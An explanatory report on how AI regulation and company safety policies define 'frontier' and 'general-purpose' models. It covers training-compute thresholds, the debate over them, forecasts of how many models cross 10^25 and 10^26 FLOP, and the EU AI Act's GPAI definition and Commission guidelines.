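# How AI capability labels become legal and corporate thresholds

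## What a capability label is and what a rule needs from it

A capability label is a term that a law or company policy uses to single out some AI models, usually the more capable ones, for special treatment. "Frontier model" and "general-purpose AI model" are examples. The European Union, the US federal government, California and New York have all attached duties to such labels, and so have the leading AI developers in their safety policies.

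Whoever writes a rule for "frontier" models has to turn the word into a condition that a developer or an official can check, because nobody can tell that a model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT) is "frontier" just by inspecting it. Much of the argument about these rules is over how to define that condition.

### From label to duty

Other fields use labels in the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report prepared for the state's governor, gives an example from US financial regulation, which labels certain banks "systemically important". The criterion, meaning the checkable condition behind the label, is total consolidated assets of $250 billion or more. The trigger, meaning the event that starts the duty, is a bank reaching that figure. The duty is to accept closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

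Two rules can have the same criterion but different triggers. Suppose the criterion is whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. One rule might impose a duty on the developer when tests show that the model can, while another might impose it when the developer fails to show that the model cannot. Under the second rule, the developer would have the duty even if the evidence was inconclusive.

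A developer can estimate the size of a training run when budgeting for it, but it learns test results only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that imposing rules on the handling of training data makes little sense if the developer discovers after release that the rules applied.

Some criteria measure the hazard itself. US law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can test for lead. Other criteria are proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for something that is hard to measure. The $250 billion figure, for example, stands in for the damage a bank's failure would do. AI rules rely heavily on proxies because nobody has a test that measures dangerous capability as directly as a laboratory measures lead.

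### Where the labels came from

"Foundation model" is the oldest of the current labels. Stanford researchers introduced it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, such as the language models BERT and GPT-3. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that these systems are unfinished. Their term described a way of building AI and carried no legal duty.

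EU lawmakers settled on wording close to what the Stanford group had rejected. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the presidency of the Council (the body of member-state governments), circulated a partial redraft of the EU's AI law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) mentioned "general purpose AI systems" mainly to exempt them, so that placing one on the market would not by itself trigger any requirement. Six months later the French presidency's draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), reversed this. It gave the term its own definition and imposed duties on systems that might serve high-risk uses, with an exemption for small and medium-sized companies. The European Parliament meanwhile wrote its own rules for "foundation models", and a Council of the EU note from the 2023 negotiations lists the topic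 under both names.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) brought the term "frontier AI" into the policy debate. It applied the term to highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. Their definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as a model built only to find toxic molecules.

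From the start, "frontier" could also mean the most advanced models, whether or not they were dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues cite an earlier definition of "frontier AI" based on closeness to the most capable existing models, and they report that some of them would have preferred to define it as work pushing the limits of what AI can do. The two meanings can cover different models, because the best model of a given year may be harmless and a dangerous one may be two years old. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

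Capability levels came from industry. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described successive levels of ability and the safeguards ("AI Safety Levels") that the company would need at each. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that no company had published such a framework before and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. The other labels set a single threshold, but a policy of this type sets several, and a model can move up through them.

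### Five kinds of criterion

Legislators and companies have mainly used five kinds of criteria to set clear boundaries for these labels: training compute, demonstrated capability, the developer's size, an official's decision, and comparison with the best existing models.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It reflects the scale of the training effort, and the developer knows it early. It is less clear how well outsiders can check it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), treats compute as something others can readily measure, monitor and verify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more cautious and notes that verification may require the ability to monitor the computing resources a developer uses. A regulator without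 that ability has to rely on the developer's own figure.

A demonstrated-capability criterion is based on what the model can do in tests, for instance whether it can find exploitable flaws in software. Anyone with adequate access to the model can repeat the test, which is an advantage over compute. The difficulty is agreeing on what to test and how. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also emphasize in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite of its own policy partly by saying that burdensome consequences had given it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached.

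Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate developers by size, measured by spending. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Officials without technical training can follow spending more easily than model design, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. The approach also covers risks that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method. But it misses a small firm with a dangerous model. It also still needs a capability label to define which research counts, and the sample wording uses models meant to "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks".

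An official's decision is a judgment based on whatever evidence the rule allows, and outsiders can check only the reasons the official publishes. Anderljung and colleagues consider letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as the technology changes. They warn that the list could grow year by year, which they call "regulatory creep", and suggest that legislatures limit this by naming the factors the regulator must consider. Without such factors, developers have to guess how the regulator will decide. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria".

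The remaining option is a relative criterion, which compares a new model with the best models already available. Anyone with both sets of test scores can make the comparison if the rule specifies which tests count.

### A relative criterion in practice: the White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), to guard the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) and to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do.

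The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gave no compute figure. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than any currently released models". The document listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2 as the models to exceed. It specified no test of overall power, so in practice each company judged for itself whether a model qualified.

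The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a think tank, noted that the commitments did not cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4, and apparently did not cover narrower systems either.

The word "currently" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the day of signing, the threshold stayed at the level of GPT-4, and practically every new model from a major developer would now exceed it. If it refers to the day of each release, the threshold rises whenever a more capable model comes out, and who has duties depends on the order of release. For example, if two companies finish equally strong models, both better than anything on the market, the commitments bind the company that releases first but not the one that releases a month later, because an equally strong model is already available.

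Later relative definitions avoid this oddity by allowing a one-year lag. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes that definition and proposes another, which includes models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. Both companies in the example would qualify under either definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges, however, that regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending.

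### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the rule's objective, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Defining AI as any system able to achieve goals would have both faults. It would cover game-playing programs but miss a self-driving car that fails at its goal because it cannot recognise pedestrians, even though such a car should concern the regulator.

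A single definition can be both too broad and too narrow, as compute thresholds are. A training run large enough to cross the threshold may produce a harmless model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than the 10^26 FLOP that US proposals favoured.

Schuett also says that a legal definition must be precise enough that people can tell whether a case falls under it, and that it should let them find out with little effort. These requirements conflict with accuracy, which is a reason not to simply pick the criterion closest to the harm. LawAI describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Each step away from the harm makes measurement easier but adds another way for the criterion to fail to track that harm. It also makes the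 criterion more vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

One response is to use the criteria in sequence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that risk, capability and compute thresholds are not substitutes for one another, and uses compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. Anderljung and colleagues likewise expected any workable definition to be over-inclusive, and wanted clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. It is acceptable for such a filter to catch too many models, but not to miss a dangerous small one, because nobody would then examine that model more closely.

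### Three ways a label drifts

Even a well-chosen criterion may change in meaning. Definitional drift, a change in what a label covers, happens in three ways.

Drafters may change both a label's definition and the duties attached to it. Between the 2021 and 2022 Council drafts, "general purpose AI system" went from a category exempt from duties to one with duties of its own. The 2021 draft defined the term by what a system was "able to perform", namely generally applicable functions, while the 2022 draft defined it by whether the provider intended the system to perform them.

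A label's meaning may also change while the texts that use it stay the same. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models from "frontier AI". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the same term for models at the edge of capability in general-purpose "or specialized domains", and includes the agents, multi-agent systems and robots built on them. It sets no compute figure and describes a boundary that is expected to move with the technology. As a result, two people can now agree that a rule should cover frontier AI while thinking of quite different systems.

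Finally, a fixed numerical threshold may become outdated as technology improves. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that threshold. According to LawAI, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the unit of measurement itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

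AI compute thresholds face the same pressure, but from two sides. Developers keep training with more compute, which is a reason to raise the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Training methods also improve, so the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls by formula as efficiency improves, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. That suits a rule aimed at dangerous models, but a rule aimed at the leading models would need a threshold that rises.

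## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A developer can estimate its model's training compute from either the model and its data or the hardware. It can then compare the estimate with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the 10^26 FLOP threshold in most US rules.

### Estimating training compute

The first method multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

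Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The computer first runs the model to predict the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

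Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two-thirds of the EU figure. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU figure but well short of 10^26. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists the same estimate.

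The second method uses the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, whose peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, it would perform about 7.5 × 10^19. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 13 weeks and would need almost a year to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

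Outsiders often have neither set of numbers. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is public. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 based on such an estimate, but an average-sized error could put the true figure below 10^25.

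Neither formula specifies which computation to count. Developers first pretrain a model by teaching it to predict a very large body of text, then refine it with further training. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the later stages usually add only about 1 percent more computation (14 percent in the largest ordinary case they know of), and that developers repeat them too often for recounting each time to be practical. EU lawmakers preferred to count more than pretraining.

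### Why rule-makers chose compute

The case for compute begins with scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found between the size of a training effort and how well the model predicts text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Scaling laws commonly take this form:

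loss ≈ floor + a × (compute)^(−b)

The floor is the loss that remains because text itself is unpredictable. Researchers fit a and b to data. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute removes about 11 percent of the loss above the floor. Loss falls steadily as compute grows, but each further reduction takes more compute, which is why developers spend so much on large runs and why the size of a run is informative.

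According to Heim and Koessler, compute is a very crude proxy for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

The advantages of using training compute as a threshold are mostly practical. Companies budget the compute for a large run in advance, so a rule can require them to protect the model from theft while it is still being trained. Compute is also hard to hide, because the company that rents out the chips can see how heavily a customer uses them without seeing the customer's data or model design. And a developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model, whereas it might be able to lower the model's score on a particular test without giving up much real ability.

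The cost of a training run also rises with its compute. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million and a 10^26 run at about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run and assuming a low price. Thresholds this expensive to reach exempt most small companies and university groups, but not permanently, because the computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that costs $70 million today would cost $7 million in seven years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a strong case for regulating through compute but warns that hardware and software progress will make many such measures less effective.

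### The dispute over compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, who headed the research group Cohere For AI at the AI developer Cohere, wrote the best-known criticism of these thresholds. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that the essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They want to use compute only to select models for closer scrutiny.

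The two sides disagree first about whether more compute makes a model more capable. Hooker points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, performs worse than a model less than a twentieth of its size. Hooker attributes this to cleaner data and better training techniques.

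These examples compare models by parameter count, but the thresholds are set in operations. Llama 3 8B is small, but training it on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A 176-billion-parameter model would use the same amount of compute on only about 680 billion tokens. A small model that beats a large one has therefore not necessarily used less compute, which makes these examples weaker evidence than they seem.

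Heim and Koessler accept that methods improve, but claim that less compute means less capability for a given design and training method, and that better methods spread gradually. Their argument describes the choice facing one developer at one moment. A statute has to apply one compute threshold to many developers for years, so Hooker's comparisons between models of different designs and dates are closer to the legislator's problem.

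Hooker also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so no one can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Heim and Koessler largely agree that this record is poor. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because the tests score answers only as right or wrong. But they argue that if nobody knows what the largest models will be able to do, regulators should look at those models first.

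Hooker makes the stronger case about the figures themselves. Hooker notes that none of the policies justifies choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number, and that known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, occur in models trained with far less compute. Heim and Koessler answer the second point by leaving privacy, copyright and discrimination to rules that apply whatever a model's compute. They answer the first by explaining what each threshold would cover. In 2024, a threshold of 10^26 covered only models larger than any yet known, whose abilities were hardest to predict, while 10^25 also covered the leading models of the day. This gives a reason to choose one figure over the other, but it isn't evidence that danger begins at either.

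Hooker also objects that the rules leave out details of how to count FLOP, which developers can exploit. Heim and Koessler agree that no standard method exists but think the details matter little while the compute of leading models grows about fourfold a year. They are right about models far above the threshold, but several models are very close to it. Epoch AI lists Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25. For these models, a disagreement of 10 or 20 percent about what to count can decide whether the developer has any duties.

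The main question is what should happen to a model once it crosses a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler propose matching the burden of each duty to the quality of the measure that triggers it. Compute would trigger light, reversible duties such as notification and testing, and the test results would trigger heavier ones. They compare this to EU law on online platforms, which requires platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks. Hooker would change the threshold, adjusting it each year to a percentile of the models released and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, likewise recommends thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

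Under Heim and Koessler's design, the developer of a model that crosses the threshold without being dangerous has to do some extra paperwork and testing. For any first filter, the more serious error is a dangerous model that stays below the threshold. How likely that is depends on how quickly developers learn to increase capability without more training compute, and there is now a good deal of evidence on that.

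### Better algorithms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. If a capability first takes 10^25 FLOP to reach, a developer can match it three years later with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP if the requirement falls threefold a year, or 10^22 FLOP if it falls tenfold.

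Those two answers differ by a factor of 37, and the evidence doesn't show which is more accurate. Epoch AI warns that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of them can change a result by almost a factor of ten.

Improvements in training efficiency also don't help every developer equally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses techniques that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one design saves 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Where this holds, rates of improvement measured on the largest models overstate how quickly small developers catch up, and a fixed threshold stays useful for longer than those rates suggest. It still stops tracking capability eventually,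 and Heim and Koessler expect regulators to revise it.

### Gains after pretraining

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Heim and Koessler expected this and other improvements made after pretraining to raise capability about as much as 5 to 20 times more pretraining compute would. They doubted that such gains would let a model skip several generations.

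OpenAI has since released the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onward. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as perplexity, another way of expressing loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

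GPT-4o and o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, had roughly equal pretraining losses, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration across the field on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

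Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to separate the two sources of progress using models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, about half of recent progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining.

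All this is a strong objection to a threshold that measures pretraining compute alone, and a weaker one to a threshold that measures total training compute, which includes reinforcement learning. But the total is harder to interpret, because scaling laws were fitted to pretraining, as Heim and Koessler point out, and an operation used for reinforcement learning may not add as much capability as one used for pretraining.

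### The fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026

The OpenAI data also show an unexpected acceleration in pretraining progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was held out for testing, and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year before the breakpoint and about 14 percent a year after it.

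Scaling laws alone give no reason to expect the curve to steepen suddenly. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion each year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. A sudden steepening means that OpenAI's compute grew much faster than before, its methods improved, or the curve is misleading. A regulator looking only at training compute would notice only the first of these.

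A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the steep line reflects a period of catching up and need not continue. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI governance, suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI concedes its test sample is small. A change in how the models split text into tokens may also have affected the earlier part of the curve.

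OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026 without a matching jump in measured capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem, which could explain why capability indices stayed on trend. From 2023 to 2025, capability had risen while the loss barely changed, so the middle link of Heim and Koessler's chain, from loss to capability, is unreliable in both directions.

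Pachocki nonetheless proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Loss is one step closer to capability than compute is, and it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. In response, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. As Lorica reports, a limit on loss would also give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder.

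Loss has two further drawbacks as a legal threshold. Different companies' losses are comparable only if the companies test their models on the same text and adjust for differences in how the models split it into tokens. And before training, a developer can plan how much compute it will use but can only forecast the loss.

### Compute spent on answering

A model also uses compute each time it answers, a process called inference. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of working before it replies, or make many attempts and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that extra inference threatens the whole strategy of training-compute thresholds, because it can make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it.

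The formula from earlier shows why adding inference to the count is awkward. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token and 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP on an answer with a million tokens of working. It would have to produce about 45 million such answers to match the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used in its training. Counting one answer would therefore barely change the total, and if every answer were counted, the total would depend heavily on how much people use the model. Ord makes the general point that a threshold including inference would depend on how the model is used as well as on the model itself, which would make it a different and more difficult kind of rule.

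Ord notes that performance eventually levels off as inference compute increases, and that a model of GPT-4's ability probably could not make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase. Getting past these plateaus takes substantial research. But compute can increase a great deal before performance levels off. Ord reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which compute rose 10,000-fold without reaching a plateau. Ord raises the possibility of keeping the 10^26 threshold for pretraining and adding a lower one for some other systems.

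Reasoning models have already made one method of estimating training compute unreliable. Epoch AI declined to infer the training compute of o1 and o3 from their test scores, because the models' additional inference had changed the relationship between scores and training compute. It still listed both as above 10^25 FLOP, based on the models they probably build on and the hardware available to OpenAI.

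### How many models cross the thresholds

That list contains 33 models with at least 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI names another 22 that it thinks fall below the figure but cannot rule out. It has high confidence in its estimates for only nine of the 33 and calls ten of the entries speculative. It estimates that two models exceed 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so it omits more than a year of releases and the true count must now be higher.

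Kumar and Manning's forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* starts from the total compute that the world will use for AI. They averaged two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, giving the lower one three times the weight, and got about 4.1-fold. They then assigned 40 percent of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent for 2027 and 2028, leaving the rest for research and running models.

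The last step divides the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when compute was concentrated in the largest models. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went into models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. The result also depends on the largest training run's share of total training compute. If that share is half, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it is a twentieth, 20 can. Kumar and Manning expect more competition at the top, and therefore more large models.

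Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts by projecting investment in the largest training run. It combines this with chip prices and the length of the run to estimate the run's size, and then estimates how many models will come close to that size. Its low and high figures come from scenarios in which investment stalls or booms.

| Source | Date of count | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
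|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, starting point | April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, list of models | mid-2025 | 33, and 22 uncertain | 2 with numerical estimates |
| Epoch AI, forecast | start of 2027 | not given | about 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | end of 2028 | 165 (90% interval: 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval: 45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, forecast | 2030 | not given | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

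The two forecasts roughly agree. If Epoch AI's central figure grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would reach nearly 120 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. That is higher than Kumar and Manning's 81 but within their interval. Both forecasts were made in the spring of 2025, so they could not include the rapid changes in pretraining that appear in the OpenAI data for 2026.

Both forecasts only approximate the number of regulated models. They draw on a database of notable models, so they miss obscure ones, and Kumar and Manning include models that may never reach the EU market. Epoch AI counts each large training run once. It counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, for instance, because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. A law that counted such models separately would cover more models than Epoch AI forecasts.

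Even so, a regulator that could examine 30 models closely may not manage 165. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but once the largest runs had grown enough, new models would escape scrutiny even if they were as capable as models examined closely a few years earlier.

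## The EU's "general-purpose AI model"

The EU AI Act sorts models into two tiers. The 10^25 FLOP threshold marks the upper tier, for models with "systemic risk". The lower tier covers every "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model), and the European Commission, the EU's executive, places its boundary at about 10^23 FLOP.

The company that develops a GPAI model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's "provider". A provider has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models in the lower tier are exempt from only the first two duties. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

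### The definition in Article 3(63)

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a GPAI model by what it can do, without a numerical threshold. The EU left this definition unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A model has to display "significant generality" and be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. The Act doesn't define these words, and in practice the Commission treats the two conditions as a single question. Under recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, a model meets both conditions if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on "a large amount of data" by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word. Article 3(63) also mentions self-supervision,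 but only as an example, so a model trained in another way can still qualify.

Developers must also be able to integrate the model into a variety of "downstream systems or applications". The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus other components such as a user interface. A model can qualify before anyone has built on it, because this criterion requires only that integration be possible. It can also qualify whether its developer offers it as a download, inside the developer's own chatbot or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

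Integration can also determine who the provider is. A developer outside the EU may supply a model to a company that builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The developer is the provider unless it has clearly ruled out use of the model on the EU market, in which case the company selling the product becomes the provider.

The definition ends by excluding models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The other conditions concern a model's abilities, but this one depends on how the model is used and whether it has been released. A model can therefore come under the definition upon release without any change in its abilities.

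### The Commission's test

A developer can't easily check whether its model has "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, provide a test. A model is likely to be a general-purpose AI model if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or generate images or video from text.

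The Commission chose compute for one half of the test because recital 98 refers to both the number of parameters and the amount of data, and compute combines the two in one number that providers can estimate. For the other half, it put language first because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission considers language the most versatile type of output. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission included those that work from text because they can produce varied content.

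The test is only indicative. In exceptional cases, a model that passes it may lack the generality to be a GPAI model, or a model that fails it may be general enough to qualify. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading, so a provider that relies on a different one risks a dispute with the Commission.

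10^23 FLOP is a small amount of compute by current standards, so the GPAI label covers many models that people would not usually call "frontier". Llama 3 8B, one of the small models in Hooker's argument against compute thresholds, took about seven times as much. A run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

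### Why the threshold rose tenfold

Three months earlier the Commission's AI Office, which supervises GPAI models, had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* based that figure on four models with about a billion parameters or somewhat more, which were trained with 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22, 7.5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

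For the final version, the Commission dropped the two models that had used the least compute. It explains in a footnote that non-commercial groups, such as academics, had trained these models purely for research, so they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. It kept the other two and added six that had used between 1.3 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Seven of the eight models on the new list used about 10^23 FLOP or more.

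The change amounts to a new reading of "a large amount of data" in recital 98. Under the formula for estimating compute, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the number in the recital, but falls below the final threshold because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

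The figure is therefore a judgment about which developers the Act should burden, based on what commercial developers were doing in 2025. The Commission did not test the eight models to find how much compute makes a model general. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and leaves open the use of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in future. In the draft, the AI Office had called benchmarks too immature for this purpose.

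The test also became less legally binding. In the draft, a model that passed was presumed to be general-purpose unless the developer rebutted this with evidence, and a model that failed was presumed not to be. The final version calls the same test an "indicative criterion".

### The Commission's examples

The guidelines include worked examples, most of them about models that use ten times the threshold and still fall outside the label.

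| Model in the example | Training compute (FLOP) | Passes the indicative test? | GPAI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on broad data from the internet | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Text model that can't perform a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Reading text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Sharpening or repairing images | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission | No, too narrow |
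| Music with sung lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Sound effects, with poor-quality speech | 10^24 | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No, wrong type of output | No |
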